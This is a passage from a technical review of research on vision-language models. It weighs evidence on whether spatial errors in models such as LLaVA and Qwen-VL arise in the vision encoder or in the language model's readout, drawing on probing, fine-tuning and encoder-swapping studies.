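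CLIP also beats LLaVA-1.5 on some tests. On EqBen-mini, another benchmark of similar images and captions, CLIP had a pair accuracy of 40.0% and LLaVA-1.5 had 32.9%. On COCO-Counterfactuals the scores were 87.7% and 57.9%, although that benchmark was built using CLIP embeddings, which may have favoured CLIP. Li and colleagues mention earlier findings that CLIP learns many rare concepts from web data, and that these concepts seldom appear in the training data of multimodal models. A language model attached to CLIP can therefore fail to use some of the information that CLIP can use on its own.

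### How patch tokens can differ when global embeddings do not

Two images can have nearly the same global embedding and still differ clearly in the patch tokens that LLaVA's language model receives.

A simplified encoder might divide each photograph into two patches and average their vectors to get its global vector. In one photograph, the left patch has the vector m, for a mug, and the right patch has p, for a plate. In the other, the mug and plate are swapped. The global vector is (m + p)/2 for both, so nothing that uses only this vector can tell the photographs apart. A language model that receives the patch vectors in order gets m, p for the first photograph and p, m for the second.

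In each layer of CLIP, the class token collects a weighted sum of the patch vectors, not a plain average, and the weights depend on the image. Position codes also make the patch vectors for a mug on the left slightly different from those for a mug on the right. The global embeddings of two such images will therefore rarely match exactly, but much of the difference can still cancel. If the patch vectors of two images differ by dᵢ and the weights aᵢ stay the same, the sum changes by an amount proportional to Σ aᵢdᵢ, which can be close to zero even when every dᵢ is large. The encoder's output patch tokens also contain far more numbers than the global embedding, 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 compared with 768.

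This argument shows only that the detail could survive in the patch tokens. Li and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA, one with the patch tokens and one with only the class token, and their full results indicate that the detail does survive there.

| Input to the language model | A: left/right | A: on/under | B: left/right | B: front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens | 68.9% | 52.4% | 78.4% | 72.5% |
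| Class token only | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 12.7% |

On the left/right pairs of subset A, the version with patch tokens got 71 right and swapped none. The version with the class token got 9 right and swapped 21. The two versions also differ in how many vectors they receive, so a third version that receives only the average of the patch tokens, as a single vector, would be a useful check.

Both versions used a lighter training method than the standard LLaVA-1.5. Although the standard model and the patch-token version shared the same unchanged encoder, the standard model scored 93.2% on these left/right pairs and the patch-token version scored 68.9%. On front/behind pairs, the standard model scored 20 points lower than the patch-token version.

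A later study, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), complicates the idea that the detail is only in the patch tokens. It examined CLIP's global embedding using computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on the CLEVR dataset, and 50% and 51% of the time on the other two datasets.

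They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its attribute, for example the cube's colour, from the frozen image embedding. The probes were right 96% of the time on the CLEVR test images, where guessing would give 12%, and 95% and 99% on the other two datasets. No combination of object and attribute appeared in both the training and test images, so the probes could not have memorised the answers. For comparison, the researchers trained an encoder to record which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Probes on its embeddings reached only 66%.

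Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image and text embeddings both encode which attributes belong to which objects, but in forms that are not aligned. Applying a single matrix to the text embeddings improved the matching between the two. They did not test spatial relations, so the class token may still lack much of the information about left and right. The failure of LLaVA's class-token version does not prove this, because a language model can also fail to use information that the vector contains.

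### Changing CLIP's data, tokens and text encoder

LLaVA differs from CLIP in much more than its use of patch tokens, so Li and colleagues added its other features to CLIP one at a time.

The researchers first tested the effect of the data. They turned LLaVA-1.5's training examples into captioned images and fine-tuned CLIP on them with the image encoder frozen. In another run, they added false captions with the position reversed, such as "on the right" for "on the left". Neither run helped, nor did fine-tuning SigLIP and EVA-CLIP on the same data, even when they also trained SigLIP's image encoder.

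This is evidence that the data alone is not the explanation, but only about 14,000 of the available captions contained a phrase such as "on the left", out of more than a million training examples. When an example had several answers, the researchers picked one at random each time, so CLIP trained on fewer of these captions than the total suggests. They acknowledge that using batches of 512 and not training CLIP from scratch also limit the conclusion.

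Next they replaced the global embedding with a combination of patch tokens. A small trained network converts each patch token, and during training the method gives more weight to patches that resemble the caption. They also removed a step in the existing code that randomly mirrored some training images. In a further version, they added an encoding of each patch's position before combining the patches.

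The table shows how many of the 103 left/right pairs in subset A each version got right and how many it swapped, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Version of CLIP | Pairs right | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on LLaVA's data | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned with reversed captions added | 1 | 0 |
| Patch tokens | 10 | 15 |
| Patch tokens and position codes | 23 | 13 |
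| The same, with several text vectors | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 11 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 26 | 26 |

The counts suggest that patch tokens did not bring an improvement, although Li and colleagues report one because pair accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.7%. The version with patch tokens gave different answers to the two photographs more often, but those answers were wrong more often than right. Position codes look more useful, with 23 pairs right and 13 swapped, though on subset B the numbers were 21 and 17. These results show at most a slight ability to tell left from right, and even the best version got far fewer pairs right than LLaVA-1.5, which got 96.

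The stronger text encoder was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, converted to produce caption vectors. It did no better than CLIP's own text encoder. A capable language model is evidently not enough if it processes the caption separately from the image and the two are compared only at the end.

### The question as prompt

In a different experiment, Li and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 work more like CLIP. They used the model's internal vector at its last token as the embedding of an image or a caption, then trained the model to match images with captions by cosine similarity, again with CLIP's image encoder frozen. Like CLIP, the resulting model produces one vector per image and no text, but it receives a question along with the image.

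The model scored 95.1% on the left/right pairs of subset A and 100% on those of subset B. CLIP's failure therefore does not come from comparing single vectors by cosine similarity, or from training with a loss based on that comparison. When the prompt asked the model to represent the image but included no question, the scores fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

The question probably matters because the converted LLaVA processes it before compressing the image into one vector. CLIP computes its image vector without the caption, so it can't adjust the vector to whether the caption concerns the mug's colour, its position or the table. The converted LLaVA still has all 576 patch tokens when it processes the question, so its attention can give more weight to the relevant patches. For "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?", the final vector can mostly represent the mug's position.

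The question also names the two objects and the two possible answers, which makes the task easier. Li and colleagues chose the wordings that gave the best results on What'sUp. On MMVP they used the benchmark's original questions, and the effect was smaller but still clear. Pair accuracy was 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without it.

CLIP's encoder did not receive the question in this experiment. The result, like those of the BlindTest probes, is therefore evidence against the idea that the encoder needs the question.

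### LLaVA-OneVision at three sizes

BlindTest offers a similar comparison with a SigLIP encoder. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision with language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and describe the vision encoders at the smallest and largest sizes as "identical". Each size comes in two versions, one trained on single images and one trained further on several images at a time and on video.

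| Language model | BlindTest mean, single-image version | BlindTest mean, further-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| 7 billion | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| 72 billion | 38.4% | 45.9% |

The largest model also gained more when the drawings became easier. Putting three extra spaces between the letters of a word raised its accuracy at naming the circled letter from 46% to 72%, and the smallest model's from 8% to 31%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues infer that the language model plays a major role in reading out the letter.

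The encoders share a design and starting weights, but their final weights differ. In *LLaVA-OneVision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze the encoder only while they trained the connector, then trained the whole model, at every size, on up to 8.8 million examples. The encoder's learning rate, which scales each update, was a fifth of the language model's. Batches contained 512 examples for the smallest model and 256 for the others, so the smallest model's encoder received about 17,000 updates and the largest model's about 34,000. Those updates also depended on the language model attached to each encoder. Some of the gap in scores could therefore come from the encoders.

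This is unlikely to matter much for line crossings, because the probe on the smallest model's encoder was already almost perfect. Nobody probed the encoders for the circled letter, the task that prompted the remark about identical encoders.

Part of the gap may not involve vision. The further-trained version of the smallest model scored 17.3% on line crossings. The three possible answers were equally common, so always giving the same one would have scored 33.3%. The model probably often gave a number outside the range or no usable answer.

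The LLaVA-OneVision paper reports that increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters added only 0.5 points on PerceptionTest, a video benchmark, and suggests that perception may depend mainly on the vision encoder. But its results table lists 49.2% for the smaller model and 57.1% for the larger, a difference of 7.9 points, which removes most of the support for that suggestion.

The three Gemma 3 models, which share one frozen encoder, would allow a cleaner comparison on BlindTest than LLaVA-OneVision does.

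## Spatial questions that the encoder can answer and the model cannot

The BlindTest probes recovered two spatial facts from the encoders of two small models, and the comparison of models with the same frozen CLIP encoder showed that the encoder preserves the distinction between left and right. Neither result shows where in the language model this information goes unused. Gazak and colleagues probed five encoders and four language models for their Sophon benchmark, then trained one part of each model at a time to find out which part had to change.

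### What a Sophon question asks

Each Sophon image is 512 by 512 pixels and shows two clouds of dots, one blue and one red, over grid lines on a grey background. A program places 30 to 60 blue dots at random, then adds a shifted, scaled or rotated copy of the pattern in red. The images contain no recognisable objects that could hint at the answer.

Suppose the program draws 40 blue dots and a red copy shifted right by a tenth of the grid's width. The question is whether the red dots should move left or right to align with the blue ones, and the correct answer is "left". Other questions are whether the two clouds are already aligned, which of two images shows the better alignment, and how many degrees the red cloud has turned. The dots lie on a line, a Cartesian (x–y) grid, or a polar grid, which gives each position as a distance from the centre and an angle.

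### Scores on dots and on photographs

The table compares average accuracy on Sophon with scores on the spatial questions in BLINK, which uses photographs. Most Sophon questions have two possible answers, each correct equally often, so guessing gets about 50%.

| Model | Sophon | BLINK, spatial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 86.0% |
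| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.7% | 81.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1% | 88.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.8% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.7% | 68.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the photographs but trails it by more than 30 points on the dots. Gazak and colleagues infer that models can answer many questions about photographs from the objects and their usual arrangement. Idefics3, the fourth open design they studied, scored in the same 47 to 52% range as the three 7-billion-parameter models in the table. A larger language model helped only slightly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.6 points more than the 7-billion one, though they ran it in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have lowered its accuracy.

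Grok's score is a poor measure of its vision because the model answered "yes" to at least 97% of the yes-or-no questions about alignment and "counterclockwise" to every question about the direction of a rotation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 of its rotation questions. Making Grok's word choice more random made its answers vary on some of the direction questions but not on the yes-or-no questions.

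Thirty untrained people recruited online scored between 84.4% and 94.4% on seven of the eight kinds of question. They scored 71.1% on the eighth, which was naming the direction on a polar grid. Each person answered three questions of each kind, so the 71.1% figure comes from 90 answers and has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

### Probing the encoders and the language models

Gazak and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of five encoders to predict the direction of the change. The encoders were CLIP, a standard SigLIP, the further-trained SigLIP from LLaVA-OneVision, the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. At each encoder's best layer, the probe reached 83 to 85% accuracy. DINOv2 did no better than CLIP, so results on these images show no sign that training on captions removed the information.

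The language models could also do the comparison when they received the dots as text. Gazak and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT a sorted list of the blue and red coordinates instead of the image. On the one-dimensional questions, its accuracy rose from 47% to 89% for judging alignment and from 41% to 85% for naming the direction. The list makes the task easier, because a shift to the right appears as a larger number in each row. Still, the result shows that LLaVA-NeXT did not simply misunderstand these questions.

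Next, they probed the language models at the position where each model is about to write its answer. The probes could tell "left" from "right" with 80 to 86% accuracy in all four open models, at every depth sampled. But the untrained models themselves scored the correct word higher than the other only 48 to 51% of the time.

Their conclusion that the signal arrives intact at the answer position is slightly too strong. The 80 to 86% covers only left and right, while the encoders' 83 to 85% is an average that includes rotations. For shifts and scalings alone, the encoder probes reached 97 to 100%. Some of the left-right information therefore seems to be lost on the way, or to become harder for a linear probe to read.

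The models also give the image plenty of attention. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention from the question's words to the image peaked in layers 13 to 16, at 42 to 49% of the total. In layer 13 it was even higher for rotation questions that the model always got wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that in several major model families, deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. This evidence is weaker than the probe results, because attention to a patch doesn't show that its vector contains the needed detail.

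### Why the signal might not affect the answer

A language model chooses its next word by comparing its last internal vector h with a vector u for each word. The score of "left" exceeds that of "right" by

(u_left − u_right)·h

Suppose h contains a component +d when the answer is "left" and −d when it is "right", where d points in the direction that the probe found. This component changes the difference in scores by ±‖u_left − u_right‖·‖d‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and u_left − u_right. If the two are perpendicular, the component has no direct effect on the choice of word, even if a probe can read the answer from it perfectly.

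Gazak and colleagues measured angles of 81 to 88 degrees (cosines of about 0.03 to 0.16). The angle alone can't explain why some models fail and others succeed, because they found the same wide angles in models that they had successfully trained on Sophon. Some of those models picked the right word 94 to 98% of the time with cosines of only 0.04 to 0.11.

### Training one part of the model at a time

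To find the part responsible, Gazak and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, also called LoRA. This method leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. Training changes only A and B. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its strength. With r = 32 and α = 64, as in the Sophon experiments, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. Researchers can apply the method to only some layers, so it also suits experiments on where a change has to happen.

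They split each language model into its last five layers and the earlier ones, which number 23 in two of the models and 27 in the other two. They then trained on 1,000 Sophon examples. With only the earlier layers trainable, Idefics3 reached 86.1%, LLaVA-NeXT 84.2% and LLaVA-OneVision 82.5% on a test in which each answer was correct equally often. These three models gained 96 to 102% as much as they did when the whole language model was trainable. Training only the last five layers recovered between −3% and 17% of the gain.

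Gazak and colleagues state that training the earlier layers alone recovers 96 to 102% of the gain from training the whole language model, for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL falls outside that range. Its score rose from 56.5% to 64.6% with the whole language model trained and to 70.8% with only the earlier layers trained, so the earlier layers recovered about 177% of the gain. Training the last layers as well gave a lower score than training the earlier layers alone.

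Changing the encoder improved accuracy very little. Training it alone left three of the four models near their starting level and raised Idefics3 by six points. Gazak and colleagues also trained the encoder and the language model together, then removed the corrections from one part at a time. Removing the encoder's corrections changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while removing those in the earlier language layers lowered it by 18 to 36 points and returned every model to its starting level.

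This is better evidence of a readout failure than the probes are. The experiment on the earlier layers left the encoder and connector weights unchanged. If LLaVA-NeXT can answer 84.2% of the questions after a change to its language model alone, the patch tokens must have contained enough information to answer them. The training set also had only a thousand examples, which would be few for learning to perceive something new. The experimenters describe the gain as routing, meaning that the models learned to connect information they already had to the right words.

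The failure of the last five layers is harder to explain. A linear probe could read "left" or "right" from the vector at the answer position, but the five layers still chose between the two words at random after training, even though they are more flexible than a linear probe. The probe may have had an easier task, since it learned a single distinction while the layers had to learn several kinds of question from the same 1,000 examples. The signal the probe detects may also have little to do with how the model produces its answer.

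### Rotation, colour and coordinates

Rotation is the main evidence that the encoders may be partly responsible for the models' spatial errors. Probes on the encoders identified the direction of rotation correctly only 57 to 78% of the time, and the lower figure is not far above guessing.

The encoders may not record rotation well, or they may record it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. An observer can detect a shift by comparing the average positions of the red and blue dots, and scaling by comparing how widely they spread. Rotating a cloud about its centre changes neither quantity, so detecting it requires matching red dots with their blue counterparts. A linear probe would detect the rotation only if the encoder had already done much of that matching.

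A low probe score can also mislead. On BLINK's photographs, probes on CLIP and on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder scored 48 to 62%, while the full models scored 69 to 89%. The full models could use the identity of the objects and the wording of the question, which the probes could not.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples containing only rotations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had only 51% accuracy on the direction of rotation, and its accuracy on Cartesian shifts had fallen from 47% to 30.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 54% on rotation direction, although it got 96% of the scaling questions right in a test where it first described the image. People estimated the angle better than GPT-5.4 on polar grids, where their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the true angle, compared with 0.47 for the model. On Cartesian grids, the correlation for people was only 0.20. Each human figure comes from just 30 answers.

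The encoder scores also come from each encoder's best layer, which is not necessarily the layer that feeds the language model. In CLIP, the spatial signal peaked in layers 5 to 7 and then faded towards the end of the encoder. LLaVA models traditionally take their patch tokens from near the end, so CLIP's probe score probably overstates how much spatial information reaches LLaVA-NeXT's language model. The fine-tuning result shows that enough reaches it to answer most of the tested questions, but an earlier layer might have provided more.

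The models learned narrow skills from Sophon. After training only on Cartesian examples, Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.0% on Cartesian questions but 51.7% on polar ones, about the same as before training. This was partly because it used the wrong words, such as "left" where the polar options were "inward" and "outward". Transfer worked much better in the other direction, with training only on polar examples raising its Cartesian score from 55.4% to 77.6%. Cartesian training did improve the polar scores of LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-NeXT, by 8.5 and 13.1 points respectively.

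Accuracy also depended on colour. With only its earlier layers trained, LLaVA-OneVision scored 95% on dots drawn in the training style, but its score fell to 65% when the dots were green and orange and to 69% when red and blue swapped roles. Changing the shape of the dots or removing the grid made little difference.

These limits are evidence against the idea that the models already had a general spatial skill that only needed to be connected. They are weaker evidence against the encoders, because a correction that ties the word "left" to red dots on an x–y grid could fail on other versions of the image even if the encoder represented them all equally well.

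### The same gap on other visual tasks

Sophon's images are unusual, but other researchers have found a similar gap with different tasks. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The models did far worse than the encoders and often scored close to chance.

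Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer on six such tasks and got accuracy similar to the encoder's. They also found that the models' multiple-choice answers resembled those given without an image. This suggests that the models favor certain answers, as Grok does with "counterclockwise".

Fu and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help by training one, five or ten extra input vectors to act as an ideal prompt. The gains were small and levelled off after the first few vectors. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Training the language model helped most, which agrees with the Sophon result, but the language model is by far the largest of the three, which may have given it an advantage in this comparison.

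### Where the coordinates in scatter plots fade

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked for a loss of spatial information at the point where the encoder passes on its vectors. They drew 768 scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes each and asked models to count the shapes, give a shape's coordinates, or compute distances and averages. InternVL3 scored 69.3%, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 55%. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one shape and never when it had 16.

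InternVL3 uses the InternViT encoder, LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP, and LLaMA-3.2 uses a CLIP-trained encoder. In all three, a probe could decode the position of a particular shape, such as the red square, with 100% accuracy. The test used combinations of x and y that were absent from the probe's training data, so it could not have memorised them.

The same kind of probe was less accurate inside the language models. Its accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer but did not reach the encoder's level. It stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which also performed best on the tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the handoff between encoder and language model is a primary bottleneck.

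For LLaVA-OneVision, this seems to conflict with Sophon, where the signal lasted through every language layer, but the two probes tested for different amounts of information. The Sophon probe had to recover one fact, left or right, while the scatter-plot probes had to recover the exact positions of up to 16 shapes. A language model could keep left or right and lose much of the detail about exact positions. It could also keep the positions in a non-linear form, a possibility Tartaglini and colleagues raise.

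Supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so many of their errors come from misreading positions. Both models still made some errors with the coordinates. In plots of 16 to 128 points, the coordinates made all three models worse at judging overall patterns, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated.

Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised the three models' scores to between 77.7% and 85.9%. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of limits in how these models are built. They may be right, but the scores alone don't show which part of a model is limited, and better training might have raised them further.

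### Slant estimates that settle on a few angles

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang and colleagues showed models images of two flat, dotted surfaces that meet at a fold and asked them to estimate the surfaces' slant in degrees from the way the dots shrink and flatten. The answers clustered on a few values, most often 0 and 45 degrees in either direction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different answers across 400 test images, and it gave one of them 208 times.

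The researchers then averaged the image vectors that enter the language model and used 2,000 other images to fit a linear formula that predicts the slant from this average. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average slant.

| Model | Encoder | R² of the linear readout | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Alibaba's own | 0.83 | 14.5° |
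| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 0.89 | 10.2° |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | 0.89 | 10.5° |

These vectors have already passed through the connector, so neither the encoder nor the connector can explain why the answers barely vary with the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's readout, and speculate that the way language models learn to write numbers contributes. Training treats 42 and 43 as different pieces of text and gives no special credit for a close answer.

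Fine-tuning the layers that combine image and text reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's mean error from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, about a third of the linear probe's error on the same test images. The vectors therefore contained more information about slant than the probe could extract, so a probe's score is best read as a minimum estimate of what they contain.

As with CLIP on Sophon, earlier layers of the encoder did better than the last ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R² for slant peaked at 0.88 in the middle of the encoder, fell to 0.77 in the final layer, and rose to 0.83 after the connector merged neighbouring vectors.

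The evidence from Chameleon, which processes images and text in a single Transformer, is less convincing. R² stayed above 0.9 until the second-to-last layer and then fell to 0.07, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the final language step discarding the slant. But attention in each layer uses the output of the layer before, and no layer follows the last one, so losing the slant from the last layer's output at the image positions can't affect the answer.

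### Two points of loss in the same models

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models use the information that a probe finds. In each question, a point or shape is marked in one image, and the model must pick its match from four candidates in a second image. The six models tested include four sizes of Qwen3-VL. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the encoder processes each image separately, so any comparison between the two has to happen in the language model.

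In the simplest version, the candidates are squiggles and the correct one is an exact copy of the marked shape. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe at the answer position reached 64%. After Zhang corrected for any preference the model had for certain letters, the probe still led the model by 21 points.

Zhang then removed, doubled or quadrupled the internal signal that the probe relied on, but the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The probe had found the right answer in the model, but the model was using something else to produce its own answer. The same could be true of Sophon, where a probe could read the answer before the last layers but training those layers failed. Gazak and colleagues did not run this test.

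In the harder version, the model must match corresponding parts across photographs of different objects of the same kind, such as the same ear on two different cats. The probe at the answer position did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B itself, at about 43%. A readout of the image vectors around the marked points scored 16 percentage points higher. The information was in the language model's image vectors but did not reach the answer position.

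The second readout had the advantage of being given the locations of the points, which the model had to find. This makes the measure useless for the exact copies, because matching two identical patches of pixels gives 100% whatever the encoder has learned. An earlier study that Zhang cites used a readout that was also given the locations, and reported 74.2% for it against 29.0% for Qwen3-VL-2B's own answers. Using a probe restricted to the answer position, Zhang found a gap of only five percentage points for that model, in a slightly different test.

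The repair also suggests that the fault is in the language model. Its attention layers have many heads, and each head computes its own weights over the earlier vectors. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that compare the two images. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the parameters, raised scores on the photographs by 25 to 28 points.

### What a better encoder adds on charts

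*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence here for a remaining weakness in the encoder. The paper first tests CLIP's own matching by having it pick a chart's true caption from a set that includes several false ones. CLIP averaged 25.5%, compared with 21.3% for guessing. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, it scored 48.6%, no better than chance.

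CLIP's vectors nevertheless contained much of the needed information. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on 250,000 chart examples with CLIP frozen. The model's average over several chart benchmarks rose from 25.9% to 53.2%, and it reached 78.4% on FigureQA.

Next they trained CLIP itself on about eight million charts and other images, using false captions that differed from the true ones in a detail such as a percentage. With this encoder, again frozen, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0%, up 2.8 points. A smaller model, with a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, rose from 49.4% to 54.1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder remains a critical bottleneck even after the language model has learned to read charts.

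Part of the improvement may come from vectors that are easier to read rather than from added information. On FigureQA, the better encoder raised the smaller model from 72.1% to 85.0%. The larger model had already reached 78.4% with the original encoder, so CLIP's original vectors seem to have contained the information needed for roughly half of that gain. The other half may reflect details that the original CLIP lost, the eight million additional examples, which the language model never received, or both. Training the language model on the same examples with the original CLIP frozen would help separate these explanations.

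## Adding, retraining and removing the encoder

Researchers can test directly whether the encoder causes the failures by changing it and leaving the rest of the model alone. If CLIP is the reason LLaVA can't tell which way a dog is facing, LLaVA should improve when researchers repair or supplement CLIP. If a model that never had a CLIP-family encoder fails just as often, CLIP can't be the only cause. Researchers have added a second encoder, retrained CLIP, swapped in other encoders and done without one. Most of these experiments changed more than one thing at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

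### Mixing DINOv2 into LLaVA

Tong and colleagues had built MMVP from image pairs that CLIP encodes alike and DINOv2 encodes differently, so they tried giving LLaVA the vectors from both encoders. They used a 13-billion-parameter language model and kept LLaVA's training data and settings.

Their simpler method adds the two encoders' vectors for each patch in a fixed ratio:

mixed vector = α · CLIP vector + (1 − α) · DINOv2 vector

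The connector then converts the mixed vectors, and the language model receives as many vectors as before. The researchers trained a separate model for each of seven ratios and tested each model on MMVP and LLaVA's instruction-following benchmark.

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pair accuracy | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0% | 76.4 |
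| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

MMVP accuracy more than tripled at 75% DINOv2, but instruction-following fell by six points. A likely reason for the fall is that DINOv2's training, unlike CLIP's, does not tie its vectors to words, so the connector has more to learn.

To avoid this loss, Tong and colleagues gave each encoder its own connector and interleaved the two sets of converted vectors in their original spatial order. The language model then received 512 vectors instead of 256. This version scored 16.7% on MMVP and 82.8 on instruction-following, a point above the original LLaVA.

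LLaVA-1.5 gained much less. Its pair accuracy rose from 24.7% (37 of 150 pairs) to 28.0% (42 pairs) with interleaved vectors at 224 pixels and to 31.3% (47 pairs) at 336 pixels. However, the 336-pixel version's score fell from 84.7 to 81.8 on the instruction-following benchmark and from 61.3 to 58.7 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs.

### What else could explain the gain

Tong and colleagues' results mostly rule out the possibility that scores rose because the language model received more vectors. Raising the original LLaVA's resolution increased the number of vectors to 576 without DINOv2, but the score only rose from 5.5% to 6.0%. The additive method raised the score without any extra vectors, and the version of LLaVA-1.5 that scored 28.0% received fewer vectors than the unmodified model. Only the 31.3% result, with 1,152 vectors, lacks a similar comparison.

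The experiment also doesn't establish that DINOv2 helped because it was trained without captions. Any second encoder might have made up for some of CLIP's errors. Pairing CLIP with SigLIP in the same way would have tested this.

The choice of benchmark is a more serious problem because the way MMVP's pairs were selected favours DINOv2. The gain on ordinary images could be much smaller, and LLaVA-1.5's scores on most of the general benchmarks fell slightly.

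The original LLaVA's improvement is also hard to interpret because its score was low. Even the best mixture did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. If DINOv2's vectors only made the model less likely to give the same answer to both images, pair accuracy would rise towards 25% even if the model had not recognised the right detail. The share of single questions answered correctly would help show whether it had, but the published results include only pair accuracy.

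The version with DINOv2 alone is also evidence that the encoder doesn't cause every error. DINOv2 gives the two images in every MMVP pair clearly different vectors, yet this model got only about 20 of the 150 pairs right. In some of the failed pairs, DINOv2 may have recorded a difference in the background and missed the detail needed to answer the question. In the rest, the language model failed to use the information it received.

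### A similar gain with the encoder unchanged

Li and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about as much without changing any of its weights. They used Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID), an existing method that changes how the model chooses each word. The model computes its scores for the next word twice, once with the image and once without. M3ID then favours the words that the image made more likely:

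new score = s_image + w · (s_image − s_none)

s_image and s_none are a word's log-probabilities with and without the image. The weight w is e^(λt) − 1 for the t-th word piece of the answer. With λ set to 0.15, w is 0.16 for the first piece and 3.5 for the tenth. The method does not change the scores when the model already gives one option a probability of at least 0.6.

Suppose LLaVA gives "right" a probability of 0.50 and "left" 0.48 for a photograph of a dog. Without the photograph, it gives "right" 0.70 and "left" 0.30, perhaps because "right" was the more common answer in its training. The image therefore moves the model strongly towards "left", but not enough to change its answer. For the first word, M3ID adds a further 0.16 times the effect of the image, which is enough to put "left" ahead.

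On MMVP, M3ID raised the pair accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 25.3% (38 pairs) to 31.3% (47 pairs). The number of pairs with exactly one right answer fell from 109 to 99, so M3ID helped mostly by making the model less likely to give the same answer to both images.

The 31.3% score equals the best result from interleaving DINOv2's vectors. The comparison is rough, because Tong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model and Li and colleagues had corrected some of the benchmark's labels. The two methods may also fix different pairs. Applying M3ID to the interleaved model would show whether the gains are cumulative.

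M3ID cannot supply visual information that the encoder lost. LLaVA-1.5's earlier errors on the pairs it gained with M3ID were therefore probably readout failures, apart from any pairs it then got right by luck. It still failed more than two thirds of the pairs, and the M3ID result does not show where those errors come from.

Training the language side can help much more than changing the decoding. In the study of slanted surfaces, Zhang and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether two surfaces met in a convex or a concave fold. The model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. After they fine-tuned the layers that combine image and text, it was right 96.8% of the time, compared with about 86% for people in earlier experiments.

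### Repairing CLIP and putting it back

Another approach is to retrain CLIP on the kind of detail it misses and then put it back into the multimodal model. Such a study needs to test both the encoder alone and the full model, because the encoder can improve without the language model using the improvement.

DIVA, un2CLIP and GenHancer use an image generator to train CLIP. The generator receives CLIP's vectors, and its errors in reproducing the image indicate what those vectors lack. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* credits these methods with large gains in fine-grained perception on MMVP. DIVA and GenHancer left CLIP's classification and retrieval scores almost unchanged, while un2CLIP improved text-to-image retrieval but lost some accuracy on ImageNet. All three need a large generative model during training, which takes a lot of compute.

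*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) uses DINOv2 as the teacher instead. Its method, KUEA, compares every two images in a batch and trains CLIP to reduce

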